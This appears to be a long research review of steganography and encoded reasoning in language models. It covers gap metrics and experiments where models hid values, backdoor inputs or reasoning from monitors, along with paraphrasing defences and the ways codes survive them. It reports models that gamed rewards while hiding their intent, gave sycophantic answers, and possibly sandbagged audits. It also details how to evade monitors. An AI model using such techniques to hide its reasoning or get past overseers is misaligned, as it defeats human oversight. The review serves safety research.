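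The normalised gap rose to 0.92 when the sentinel was the model that used ordinary words. The same sentinel had a gap of 0.70 on reasoning from the model with two code words. The unfamiliar words in that case were "Sun" and "Moon", while for the sentinel with a gap of 0.29 they were "East" and "West". Counting unfamiliar words would not have predicted the difference, since there were two in each case, but the second sentinel could already decode the other half of the code.

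### Stronger ciphers, other questions and more time

The researchers used Rot13, a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, to check that the gap grows with the strength of a code. They gave the receiver a plain chain of thought and the sentinel a copy with some of the words enciphered. Both readers were Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. With half the words in cipher, the normalised gap was about 0.20 for coin flips, 0.41 for school maths problems and 0.55 for harder multiple-choice questions. With every word in cipher, it reached 1 on all three. Because the receiver saw the plain text, this test shows that the measure responds as it should, but not whether a model could reason in Rot13.

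The choice of sentinel affected the results even when nothing was in cipher. Reading the maths reasoning raised the 14-billion-parameter receiver's accuracy from 32% to 91% and a 3-billion-parameter sentinel's from 15% to 93%. The sentinel gained more because its accuracy without the reasoning was so low, and the normalised gap was about −0.32.

The researchers had written all the numbers as words, since Rot13 leaves digits unchanged. When they left the digits in, the gap depended on the question. They planted sentences such as "I am in evaluation mode" in about half of the chains of thought, then asked both readers either to answer the original problem or to say whether the text mentioned testing. On the multiple-choice questions, with every word in cipher, the normalised gap was 1 for the planted sentence but only about 0.09 for the answer, because the sentinel could still follow the numbers.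 An auditor who tested only the answer would have concluded that the text hid almost nothing.

More time to think also reduced the gap. The researchers gave ordinary Qwen models the coin-flip reasoning with "Sun" and "Moon" and let them reason about it before answering. Each time a model was about to finish, the researchers added the word "Wait" to make it think longer. As the token allowance grew, the gap fell and the models more often wrote out that "Sun" meant heads and "Moon" meant tails. The gaps from the other coin-flip tests therefore apply to a sentinel that must answer at once, and a monitor with time to work on the text might miss less.

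In a harder test, the researchers taught GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters. The model solved programming problems while planting a backdoor, a flaw that only one secret input triggers. The auditing task was to recover that input from the reasoning. With GPT-5 as the sentinel, the normalised gap rose from 0.32 after 2,000 training examples to 1.00 after 6,000.

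GPT-5 often returned an empty answer when it received the cipher, possibly because its safety training discourages it from working on disguised text. With GPT-4.1 as the sentinel, the gap after 6,000 examples was only 0.20. The receiver had also become worse at reading its own cipher, recovering 87% of the secrets after 5,000 examples but only 24% after 6,000. Over the same interval, the plain gap with GPT-5 fell from 56 percentage points to 24, while the normalised gap rose from 0.65 to 1.00. A normalised gap can therefore look alarming even when the receiver gets little from the message.

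### Loan summaries with planted codes

Anwar and colleagues also used invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality determined the correct decision. Someone who looked only at the finances would be right about 70% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned models to hide nationality in summaries of the applications, using six codes, and to read the decision back from a summary. One code put the headings in capitals or lower case, another chose between the words "employment" and "job", and a third described the same facts favourably or unfavourably.

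The receiver was right every time with all six codes. The sentinel, trained on ordinary summaries, was right between 48% and 74% of the time. This left gaps of 27 to 52 percentage points, so the measure detected every code.

A fault in the test caused part of the largest gap. The summaries with coded headings were longer and more cautious than those the sentinel had learned from, and it accepted applicants regardless of their finances. When the researchers had it first rewrite each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which would reduce the gap from 52 points to about 35. Rewriting did not work for a code that added invented categories such as credit history. The receiver had learned to use these categories to identify the nationality, but they misled the sentinel.

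### Tone as an open code

In another version of the loan task, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants were always accepted. The researchers trained a Qwen model with reinforcement learning to write gloomy summaries for English applicants and positive ones for Welsh applicants, with a penalty for mentioning nationality. The model then made a decision using only its own summary and was correct about 90% of the time, so the tone evidently carried information that the finances did not.

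Even so, there was no positive gap between the trained model and the original Qwen model. When the auditor asked for the loan decision, both reached about 88% accuracy with the summary, but the original model gained twice as much from it, so the normalised gap was −1.00. When the auditor asked for the applicant's nationality, neither model gained anything, and their accuracy was 44% and 46%.

Anwar and colleagues conclude that the summary uses an open code, because any capable model can tell a gloomy summary from a positive one. By their definition, it isn't steganographic. That definition is sensible if the concern is a private code. But a loan officer could correctly predict a rejection from a gloomy summary without realising that the applicant's nationality had made it gloomy. So even when the gap is zero, a reader may not be able to tell from the text why a model made its decision.

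The result also depends on which model is the sentinel. In the experiment with planted codes, favourable and unfavourable descriptions of the same facts produced a gap of 28 percentage points. That sentinel had learned to make decisions from ordinary summaries, where tone was probably a poor guide, so it may have missed a signal that the original Qwen model detected immediately.

### When a gap can be trusted

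To measure a gap, an auditor has to intercept the message, replay it to both readers, and observe their decisions without letting those decisions cause real harm. This is usually possible with chains of thought, because any language model can read the text and the auditor can run the resulting actions in an isolated test environment. The hidden information must also affect a decision during the test. If a receiver stores an instruction and acts on it a month later, the gap may be zero.

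A test can also miss hidden information if it leaves out something the receiver will see in real use. Anwar and colleagues prove this with roughly the following construction. The receiver has to answer a yes-or-no question, and a coin is tossed only in real use, where both the receiver and the sentinel see it. The sender hides one bit, which tells the receiver to answer yes on heads and no on tails, or the reverse. The test has no coin, so the bit doesn't help the receiver and the gap is zero. In real use, the receiver combines the bit with the coin toss and always knows the answer, but the sentinel still can't read the bit. A model's awareness that it is being tested could play the same role as the coin.

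No finite list of auditing questions can rule out hidden information either. Anwar and colleagues show how to construct, for any such list, a message that hides something irrelevant to every question on it but useful for another. Adding questions can reduce the amount of hidden information that goes undetected, but can't eliminate it. Tying the measure to a question does have the advantage of ignoring hidden information that doesn't affect the decision. A watermark would normally produce no gap, but a single hidden bit could produce a large one if it changes an important decision.

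Prompts matter because the definition compares the best that each reader can do, while an experiment measures only how well they do with particular prompts. The measured gap will be too large if the prompt suits the sentinel badly, as it did with the coded headings, and too small if it suits the receiver badly. A receiver that recognises the test could also do badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues think this would be harder than in an ordinary test, because ignoring the message completely would look suspicious, and to fail convincingly the receiver would have to match the sentinel's ability, which the auditor can keep secret.

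A sentinel that is too weak produces a gap even when nothing is hidden. In one example from Anwar and colleagues, the message is a noisy measurement of a yes-or-no fact. A reader that interprets it properly is right about 69% of the time, while a sentinel that always answers yes is right half the time. The gap of 19 percentage points is entirely due to the sentinel being less capable. The researchers recommend comparing several sentinels, because a gap that persists with highly capable ones is better evidence of a code.

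If the aim is for people to follow a model's reasoning, a very capable sentinel has the opposite problem, because it may understand things that they can't. For that purpose, Anwar and colleagues suggest using human readers as the sentinel, or a model that approximates human understanding. A message would then count as steganographic if it contained information that mattered to the decision and that people couldn't extract, even if other models could read it easily.

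## What language models have been shown to hide in text

Researchers themselves planted most of the codes they have measured so far. Without that help, current language models can easily hide a value they already have, but hiding a calculation while they carry it out is much harder. They have hidden calculations mainly after long training, or on tasks that are very simple or leave them many arbitrary choices.

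### An election year in an opening sentence

In an early demonstration in 2023, Roger and Greenblatt fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to give whichever answer to a political question would please the user, which is called sycophancy. The user's biography revealed their politics only indirectly. For example, a user born in 1950 might say they liked the president who won the election when they were 22. The model has to work out that the year was 1972, recall that the winner was Richard Nixon, a Republican, and conclude that the user is probably conservative.

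Some models learned to begin with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for a presidential election between 1952 and 2020. For example, "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" meant 1972. Their answers never mentioned an election, but they matched the user's politics significantly more often than the answers of models that had to respond immediately. Those models couldn't work out the user's politics, so they couldn't tailor their answers to the user.

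The improvement came from the choice of opening sentence, not from the extra text it gave the model to work with. The researchers trained another model to open with one of the same 18 sentences chosen at random, and it did no better than the models that answered immediately.

The demonstration shows that a model can hide an intermediate result in its own text and use it later. But the researchers invented the code and taught it to the model with 2,000 examples, the model hid only one result at a time, and in two of the six training runs it never learned to use the code accurately.

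### What models can work out without writing it down

A model that answers correctly after writing disguised text may not have needed the text. Schulz and colleagues therefore compare every result with a no-reasoning baseline, which is the same model's accuracy when it has to answer immediately. Only accuracy above this baseline is evidence that the text helped.

The baseline can be surprisingly high. In one of their tasks, a value starts at 0 and either flips or stays the same at each of ten steps. GPT-5.5 gave the correct final value in 45 of 50 cases without writing any reasoning, so hidden reasoning could improve its accuracy only slightly. The researchers therefore also used a shell game, in which a ball sits under one of five cups and a series of moves rearranges them. If a standard conjecture in computer science is true, a transformer can track the ball internally for only a limited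 number of moves, and in longer games it has to write down the ball's position along the way.

Meaningless text can also raise a model's accuracy. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) placed filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between a problem and the answer. The filler was the same for every problem, so it couldn't contain information about the answer. The filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic. Some of the 13 models they tested didn't improve with the counting filler, and the most useful filler differed between models and tasks.

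Extra computation at the filler positions may explain part of the gain, but it can't explain all of it, because in one test with Qwen3-235B the gain remained even when those positions had no access to the question.

Filler also helped Opus 4.5 follow an instruction that the user didn't see. The model had to write "N/A" instead of the answer whenever the product of two numbers was odd. It did so in 33.5% of those cases without filler and 44.5% with it, and its multiplication was as accurate as before. Filler made no significant difference with two rules that were more complicated. The filler contained no hidden message, so this isn't steganography, but a monitor reading the text would have missed the calculation.

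Filler text is a tougher baseline for hidden reasoning than an immediate answer, because it gives a model extra token positions, as writing a disguised paragraph does. *Nascent Encoded Steganographic Thoughts* (NEST), a 2026 evaluation of 28 models, found that they could not yet sustain hidden reasoning in complex maths and arithmetic, but had some success on a simplified counting task.

### An early sign that didn't hold up

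Zolkowski and colleagues reported more encouraging results for hidden reasoning in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025). They found that leading models could pass on hidden values. They also asked GPT-4.5 to track which way something was facing over 3 to 12 moves while answering an unrelated question. The model was correct about 75.5% of the time when instructed to hide its working in the answer, compared with 72.1% without that instruction.

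Schulz and colleagues tried to replicate this with seven models of similar ability, because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. The instructions for hiding the working also explained the task again, but the baseline prompt did not. When they added the explanation to the baseline, six of the seven models improved by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points without hiding anything.

One of the two codes then gave no model an advantage. The other still helped two models, by 5.3 and 3.7 points in a larger follow-up. But when the researchers decoded the answers, the values they recovered were no more accurate than guesses. The instruction to use a code had helped the models even though they didn't use the code. Schulz and colleagues think the instruction may have made the models go through the moves one at a time, but they haven't tested this.

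### Three skills compared

Schulz and colleagues (September 2026) compared steganographic messaging, encoded reasoning and steganographic reasoning in their main experiments. They gave the models codes based mostly on formatting, so a model could hide values without changing what its sentences meant. GPT-5-mini monitored the texts and rated how suspicious each one looked on a scale from 1 to 10. It didn't know the codes, so a low rating means only that nothing looked out of place.

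The researchers first prompted eight leading models with a description of a code and two worked examples. Several could pass on values they had been given without attracting suspicion. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash encoded 87% of its values correctly, compared with 20% by guessing, and the monitor's average rating was 1.2, about the same as for ordinary text. The researchers left Claude models out of this test because those models often refuse such requests.

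None of the models could reason steganographically in the shell game. They hid the first few positions of the ball correctly but did no better than chance on later ones, and their final answers were no more accurate than the no-reasoning baseline. They had probably worked out the early positions internally and then written them in code, which is hidden messaging and not hidden reasoning. Even when the models could reason openly in code words, only GPT-5.5 was more accurate than the baseline.

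The skills differed more clearly under reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to track a value that could flip at each of five steps. It learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about 100 training steps, with nearly perfect accuracy in both. Its accuracy in steganographic reasoning was only 69% after 760 training steps.

That 69% is close to the 70% a model would average by getting the first two binary values right and guessing the other three. The trained model did roughly this, always getting the first value right and performing near chance from the third onwards. The need to avoid suspicion doesn't explain the failure, because the same monitor judged the messaging run. The choice of code doesn't explain it either. When the model could design its own code, it reached at least 98% in the two easier skills but never rose above 59% in steganographic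 reasoning.

A model may fail at reinforcement learning because it never produces the right behaviour by chance. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem by training the model on finished examples. Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned six models, with 30 billion to 975 billion parameters, on answers that already contained the correct hidden values. One task was to keep a running total and record its remainder after division by three, and the other was the shell game. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to get 95% of the hidden values right.

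| Model | Running total, messaging | Running total, steganographic reasoning | Shell game, messaging | Shell game, steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not by 21,000 | 1,900 | not by 19,000 |
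| Inkling | 1,000 | not by 2,000 | not tested | not tested |

Where models did learn steganographic reasoning, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Every model learned encoded reasoning within 200 steps. Schulz and colleagues suggest that steganographic reasoning is difficult because, to produce each hidden value, the model must decode the previous one, update it and encode the result, all while continuing a sensible answer to another question. Their experiments weren't designed to test this explanation.

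The skill can also appear suddenly. For its first 4,300 training steps on the running total, Qwen never got all nine values in a sequence right, and its success rate was still below 10% at around step 9,500. The rate then passed 90% within about 900 steps. An evaluator who stopped at step 9,000 would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't learn the skill.

High accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses its hidden values, so the researchers changed one of them and let the model continue. Only 2.5% of Qwen's later values followed the error when they changed its first value, but 80% to 95% did when they changed a value after the fourth. Qwen evidently recalculated short sequences internally but relied on its hidden text for longer ones. Nemotron returned to the correct running total more often than it followed the error, so its high score is weaker evidence of steganographic reasoning.

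### A task full of arbitrary choices

Models did much better when the visible task was a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items with the highest total value that fit within a bag's weight limit. The model was prompted to try several random combinations and report the best. Since no particular combination was required, each one could carry a hidden bit without making the answer worse.

GPT-5.5 had to track a value through 24 possible flips while working on the knapsack problem. It gave the correct final value 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately, and it hid all 24 intermediate values correctly. This is clear evidence of steganographic reasoning in a leading model that had no training in the task beyond a description of the code and eight examples. The other eight models' accuracy fell to chance before the end.

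Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned a nine-step version within about 20 steps of reinforcement learning, although it had failed a five-step task with a less convenient cover text. In that run, the researchers rewarded each correct hidden value. Ordinary training would more likely reward only the final answer, and with that reward the same model learned nothing in 40 steps. With the same reward, the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% accuracy by step 30, and its hidden values became correct too. Its text was more conspicuous, with an average suspicion rating of 5.2. The prompt had also described the code, so the model didn't have to invent one.

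Knapsack problems are an unusual place to hide a message, but many ordinary tasks also involve choices that hardly matter. A coding agent, for example, has to name variables, and Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors pay particular attention to such choices. They acknowledge that they tested the leading models only through prompts and trained mostly smaller ones. The stronger model was the one that succeeded in both the prompted and the outcome-only knapsack tests, so models may stop failing on the other tasks as they improve.

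### What training against monitors has produced

These experiments deliberately taught or requested hidden reasoning. Other researchers have penalised what a monitor objects to and watched what the model does instead.

Mathew and colleagues found in *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024) that reinforcement learning under such a penalty could lead models to pass each other hidden information without being told to. Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model against a monitor that looked for reward hacking, or earning a high score by cheating on the task. The model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention to cheat. According to Artem Karpov, it made up excuses in some of its reasoning for not implementing a unit test. Baker's results don't show that the new text contained a code. The model may not have needed written reasoning to cheat, in which case it could leave its intention out.

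*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model still uses its reasoning after a penalty on certain strings changes the wording. In a multiplication task, a small Qwen model switched to another way of writing the operation each time the researchers extended the list of forbidden strings. In a coin-flip task, it learned to replace "heads" and "tails" with single letters.

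To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning themselves, using the same letter on every problem. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, roughly as expected if the model relied on the letter, which would be right about half the time. When they wrote a start without a letter, accuracy stayed at 98%.

In another task, a model answered questions about what the characters in a story believed and was penalized for using their names. It learned to refer to them in other ways, such as by nickname, and did the same for characters whose names had never appeared in training. Penalizing a few words could therefore teach a model to avoid a whole category of words.

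However, these codes were easy to read. Karpov argues that this isn't steganography, because the letters are in plain view and a monitor could ask the model what they mean. Schulz and colleagues also count the coin-flip result as encoded reasoning. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the text did get past the monitor in the experiment. But a list of forbidden strings is a very weak monitor, and most readers of the coin-flip reasoning would probably work out the code.

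The researchers also had to adjust the training. They let the model learn the coin-flip task before introducing the penalties, and they penalized very short answers so that it couldn't avoid the monitor by writing nothing. Even then, only one of the three main runs learned the code within six hours.

Baherwani and colleagues used a stronger monitor and found less hidden reasoning. They gave Qwen3-235B two maths problems at once and rewarded it for solving the second. GPT-4o monitored the reasoning about the first problem and penalised anything relevant to the second. The model wrote almost nothing useful in the monitored part and still got the second problem right 96.5% of the time. Removing that part lowered its accuracy to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token restored the accuracy completely, so the monitored part did not need to contain a message.

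This is limited evidence that models avoid hiding reasoning, because Qwen could reason openly about the second problem afterwards. To discourage this, the researchers rewarded Qwen for keeping the second piece of reasoning short relative to the first, but Qwen padded the first piece with more work on the first problem.

A different reward did produce a simple private convention. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded the model for reasoning that led it to the right answer but misled its original version. It learned to state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong one. The original model followed the later argument to the wrong answer, while the trained model used the cue word as a signal to return to the earlier answer. Every word was ordinary English, and a human reader would probably have made the same mistake.

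### Testing reasoning traces from production models

Nobody knows what a hidden message in a real model's chain of thought would say. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (Fabien Roger, Anthropic, 2025) avoids this problem by testing whether the exact wording matters. The researchers collected 10,000 chains of thought in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved maths problems correctly, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them under rules meant to standardise the style. They then trained two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, the version from before its reasoning training, one on the originals and the other on the paraphrases.

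If the originals depended on a code in their wording, such as the choice between bullets and numbers in a list, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse. On 1,500 attempts at problems from the MATH benchmark, the two copies performed almost equally well. Training with empty reasoning gave much worse results, so the reasoning was important. In a related test with a weaker base model, counting from 1 to 3,000 did not work as a substitute for the reasoning either.

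Roger used the small difference between the copies to estimate how much a code could have contributed. If paraphrasing disrupts at least a fifth of any code, the code contributed at most about five times the difference, or roughly 7 percentage points. Written reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points. Roger said a difference of about 5 points in a future model would be very concerning, because most of its reasoning might then be in code.

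The estimate depends on how much the paraphraser changed. If it consistently replaces numbered lists with bullets, any code based on the choice of list survives, and the new model can learn the altered version. Roger tried to prevent this by having the paraphraser standardise the text and vary its wording at random. One commenter worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might recognise and preserve a code used by a closely related model, but Roger thought this very unlikely. A code based on meaning rather than style could survive any faithful paraphrase.

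Other problems could make the two copies differ even if there is no code. For example, an unusual style may be harder for the base model to learn. Performance was slightly worse when the researchers paraphrased the text in separate chunks, but those paraphrases were less consistent in style and hadn't gone through the same filtering. The paraphrases also weren't perfectly faithful. In one, "Let me double-check this computation" became "This is wrong" followed by a similar sentence, although the computation was correct.

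Paraphrasing a model's reasoning while it works, so that it never sees its own wording, would confuse the model even if it used no hidden code. In an exploratory trial, just asking Claude to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, reduced its accuracy by 7%.

The test could also miss a code in Claude's reasoning if the copy trained on the originals didn't learn it. In Schulz and colleagues' experiment, Qwen needed 10,200 training steps to learn steganographic reasoning in the running-total task, even with the training focused on the hidden values. A base model might not learn an unknown code from 10,000 chains of thought, and both copies would then perform equally well. The test also covers only information that helps with maths, so paraphrasing could remove a hidden message about something else without affecting the score.

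Anthropic has since included this kind of test in its system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. One card has a section called "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking". An online summary of a later card, for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), *Section 4b*, reports accuracies of about 86.4% to 86.6% after training on original and paraphrased reasoning, and 16.3% after training on empty reasoning. By Roger's method, a difference of 0.2 points would limit a code's contribution to about one point, compared with 70 points for the reasoning as a whole. This is good evidence that the model's maths performance doesn't depend on a code that paraphrasing removes, but the same weaknesses apply.

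### The odd words in o3's reasoning

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 repeatedly uses words that seem out of place in its chains of thought, including "disclaim", "overshadow", "marinade", "vantage" and "illusion". Schulz and colleagues based the vocabulary for one of their codes on these words. If the words carry information for o3, it is using a private convention. This would count as encoded reasoning rather than steganography, because anyone can see that the words are strange.

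Illegible words in a chain of thought may also mean nothing. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever appears in successful chains of thought, including words that didn't contribute to the success. Or the illegible words may help the way filler does, by giving the model more positions to compute in. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* argues that people have overstated the pressure on models to develop compressed or alien languages, and that illegible reasoning could have many other causes.

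Changing the words would help to distinguish these explanations. If o3 did just as well without the words, they would probably be a by-product of training. If it did worse when they were removed but just as well when they were replaced with random ones, they would be acting as filler. A private convention would be more likely if replacing "vantage" with "marinade" consistently changed the later reasoning, as changing a hidden value did in the experiments by Schulz and colleagues.

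## Defences against hidden encodings

Changing the wording of a model's messages can show whether it relies on a code, and can also break the code. A monitor that rewrites every message before it reaches the receiver can do this without anyone detecting or even suspecting hidden information. The postal censor who changed "dead" to "deceased" did this by hand. For language models, the usual tool is a paraphraser, a trusted model that rewrites a message to keep its meaning and remove any information hidden in the wording.

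### Rewriting messages with a weaker model

A paraphraser that understood the hidden code could copy it into the new text. Roger and Greenblatt therefore proposed using a model too weak to understand it. In most of their 2023 experiments, GPT-4 wrote the answers and GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote them. They expected a weak model to paraphrase well enough because rewriting a good answer is often easier than coming up with one.

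Their test has four steps:

1. The sender answers a question and hides a random string of bits in the answer.
2. The paraphraser rewrites the answer.
3. The receiver tries to recover the bits from the new version.
4. A judge scores the quality of both versions.

The number of hidden bits that survive paraphrasing means little without the quality score, because a paraphraser could block every code by deleting all the text. The quality score also matters for the sender, which would lose reward in training if its code ruined its answers.

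The researchers wrote the codes themselves and gave the sender and receiver any programs they needed. Some codes slightly biased the choice of words. Others used the opening sentence, a number near the start or an invented acronym. They meant this setup to be harder to defend against than a model's own codes, though they acknowledged that a model with long training might find subtler ones that people wouldn't think of.

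One set of instructions told the paraphraser to keep the meaning of the answer. Another also included the question and told the paraphraser to keep only what was relevant. In almost every case, fewer than 2 bits of hidden information per answer (about 3 bits per kilobyte of text) survived paraphrasing. Only the codes that damaged the answers most got more than 1 bit through.

A kilobyte is about 170 words of English, so at about 3 bits per kilobyte, a 20,000-word chain of thought could still carry about 350 hidden bits, more than enough for a password. Roger and Greenblatt were mainly worried about hidden reasoning, though, and judged this rate too low to be much use for that.

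Paraphrasing also made some answers worse. On open-ended instructions, GPT-4 compared the answers with those of an older model, and paraphrasing lowered their win rate by 8%. On maths questions, the loss was very small compared with the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. At 2023 prices, adding the paraphraser raised the cost of an answer by only 5%, but it made users wait 50% longer because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only about twice as fast as GPT-4.

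The maths questions also made it possible to check whether the paraphraser was simply answering them itself. Its paraphrases of GPT-4's explanations kept almost all of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo. They also scored better than new explanations that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. But the judge scored how good the reasoning looked and ignored whether the final answer was right, so subtle errors introduced by the paraphraser might not have lowered its scores.

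Roger and Greenblatt assumed that a developer would train the paraphraser after training the sender, so their test left out codes that exploit patterns in how a particular paraphraser rewrites text. A sender that can keep learning may adapt to the paraphraser. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that agents in repeated exchanges could build up a hidden channel even when a paraphraser rewrote their messages from the start.

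### Choices that a weak model can't remake

The paraphraser has to be weaker than the sender for the overseer to trust it, and this limits what it can change. Suppose the sender's answer includes a very large prime number for use in encryption. The paraphraser may identify the choice of prime as a possible hidden message but be unable to generate a different prime. The same problem arises when the sender illustrates an abstract idea with an example. To remove any information hidden in the choice of example, the paraphraser would have to find a different one and rebuild the explanation around it.

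In other cases, the paraphraser can't reliably identify which parts of the text are safe to change. If a program calls two functions in sequence, their order could encode a hidden bit. Swapping them might break the program, and finding out can require a detailed understanding of the rest of the code.

An invented acronym is hard for a different reason: the paraphraser may take it for a real one and keep it. Roger and Greenblatt estimate how much gets through when the receiver and the paraphraser each notice a hidden message of n bits a fraction q of the time, independently of each other. The message arrives only if the receiver notices it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the average is

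nq(1 − q)

If the receiver and the paraphraser each independently notice a 30-bit message 90% of the time, the receiver notices it and the paraphraser misses it in only 9% of cases. That averages 2.7 bits per answer. If each notices it half the time, the average is 7.5 bits. A long message can therefore get a useful amount of information past a paraphraser that usually catches it.

Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising the sender for text that is hard to paraphrase. A judge could also require the standard example of an idea, a prime from a common software library, or coding rules that leave fewer optional choices. They tested a simpler penalty, based on GPT-3.5-Turbo's rating of how suspicious each answer looked. This caught the cruder acronyms. But when the sender checked its own answers and replaced the suspicious ones with ordinary answers, it avoided the penalty and still sent an average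 of 2 hidden bits.

Later evidence from software development suggests that paraphrasing can reduce performance by far more than 8%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with ChatDev, a system in which several language-model agents write programs together. The agents tried to make five simple games, ten times each. Without paraphrasing, 15 of the 50 attempts passed and 16 failed completely. When a paraphraser rewrote the agents' messages, 4 passed and 30 failed completely. When the paraphraser also took the context into account, the figures were 3 and 33.

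Both paraphrasers clearly reduced the agents' success, and the difference between them is too small to mean much. Agents that write software together need to agree on exact names and specifications, so a rewording that seems harmless in an essay could cause a mismatch. Paraphrasing eliminated most of the agents' successes, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that some covert channels remained.

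Errors can also accumulate when a message is paraphrased many times. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered ten factual questions about each version. It got about 96% right at first and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Some of the styles were humorous or aimed at teenagers, which probably distorts facts more than careful paraphrasing does, and newer models should do better. But paraphrasing at every step of a long chain of agents would create many chances for error, and the monitor would be reading the erroneous version.

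### Codes that survive a faithful paraphrase

An accurate paraphrase preserves any code that depends on a message's meaning. For example, a sender could write about pasta to mean no and about rain to mean yes, and a faithful paraphrase would keep the topic. The signal in the loan summaries, which conveyed a decision through their tone, could also survive, because a paraphraser that keeps the meaning of a gloomy summary will probably keep its tone.

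Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, tested a code based on how a model reasons. Four open-weight models wrote chains of thought for maths and science questions, then edited each step to carry one random bit. A step encoded 1 if it included a warning about how the approach might go wrong, and 0 if it didn't. Chains carried four to seven bits on average, depending on the model and the questions.

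Without paraphrasing, the receiver recovered the entire message at least 95.5% of the time for the three models tested. After an ordinary paraphrase, it did so 89% to 99% of the time on the science questions and 30% to 86% on the maths questions. The code had almost no effect on the models' final answers, so a user would not notice a drop in quality.

For comparison, Zhou and May also had the models mark each 1 with a stock phrase. That code did worse for every model on both sets of questions, though the receiver still recovered 76% to 90% of the messages on the science questions. A faithful paraphrase will often keep a stock phrase such as "let's check" because the phrase has meaning. The comparison therefore probably understates how much better paraphrasing works against codes that depend only on the choice of synonyms.

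The code's survival depended heavily on which model did the paraphrasing. Replacing the usual paraphraser with a different model lowered recovery on the maths questions by 38 percentage points for one sender and raised it by 29 for another. Replacing the receiver made little difference. Evidently, any capable model could read the code once it knew what kind of behaviour to look for, and a monitor could use that knowledge too.

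Zhou and May therefore tried a strategy-aware paraphraser. They told it which behaviour carried the bits and instructed it to smooth out that behaviour while keeping the rest of the meaning. The table shows how often the receiver still recovered the entire message on the science questions.

| Model | Ordinary paraphrase | Strategy-aware paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 92% | 20% |
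| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 89% | 20% |

Guessing would succeed roughly 5% of the time, so the channel still carried some information. But by Roger and Greenblatt's formula, its capacity fell from about four bits per chain to less than one.

This result is limited because the researchers told the defender where to look. They also tested only one behaviour, one set of questions and three models. A defender who didn't know which behaviour carried the code would have to guess, or smooth out many behaviours at once. Removing warnings about what might go wrong could also make a chain of thought less helpful to the receiver and less informative to the defender, because such warnings are often a useful part of reasoning.

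Removing the chain of thought would close the channel, but models lose too much accuracy without it. When Zhou and May told three of the models to answer without reasoning, their accuracy fell by 20 to 33 percentage points on the science questions and 28 to 43 on the maths questions.

### Training a paraphraser to translate the code

A paraphraser can make a hidden message either useless to the receiver or readable to everyone else. Anwar and colleagues trained one to make the message readable. They reused the coded coin-flip reasoning, and the sentinel, or trusted reader, was the model that reasoned in ordinary words.

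The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to rewrite this reasoning. They rewarded it for reducing the steganographic gap between the receiver and the sentinel, and penalised it whenever its version changed the receiver's answer. Without the penalty, it could have closed the gap by writing nonsense that helped neither reader.

The trained paraphraser almost eliminated the gap, because the sentinel gained much more from the reasoning than before while the receiver gained as much as before. A second paraphraser, trained to preserve answers but not to reduce the gap, helped the sentinel much less.

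This approach suits oversight better than destroying the code, because the receiver keeps its reasoning and the monitor can read it. It also provides a way to choose between existing paraphrasers, by measuring the gap each one leaves.

The training needs questions with known answers, access to the receiver, and examples of the code in use. If the auditor's questions don't cover what the text hides, the paraphraser earns no reward for translating it. The coin-flip code also had only four words, all visible. Training might work less well on a code that the paraphraser could rarely decode by chance, because it would have few or no successes to learn from.

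### A person who restates the message

A person could replace the paraphraser, reading each message, trying to understand it and passing it on in their own words. This should remove codes that depend on formatting, synonyms or strange vocabulary. A person is also less likely than a similar language model to recognise and preserve the sender's private associations.

If a person had to restate every message between the networks, the networks could no longer exchange anything too complicated for that person to understand. Supporters of the idea see this as a possible benefit, since an overseer can't judge a message they don't understand. But just reading a 20,000-word chain of thought at 240 words a minute takes more than 80 minutes, so a person couldn't restate the many thousands of chains that training may involve. A person could more realistically restate the few messages that lead to important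 actions.

Nobody seems to have tested human restatement against hidden codes, but it has the same weakness as any other faithful paraphrase. A person would restate a message about pasta as another message about pasta, so a code carried by the choice of topic would survive. Private conventions can survive too. Someone who understood Lazaridou and colleagues' caption "Mike has a hat" and restated it as "Mike is wearing a hat" might still pass on its private meaning.

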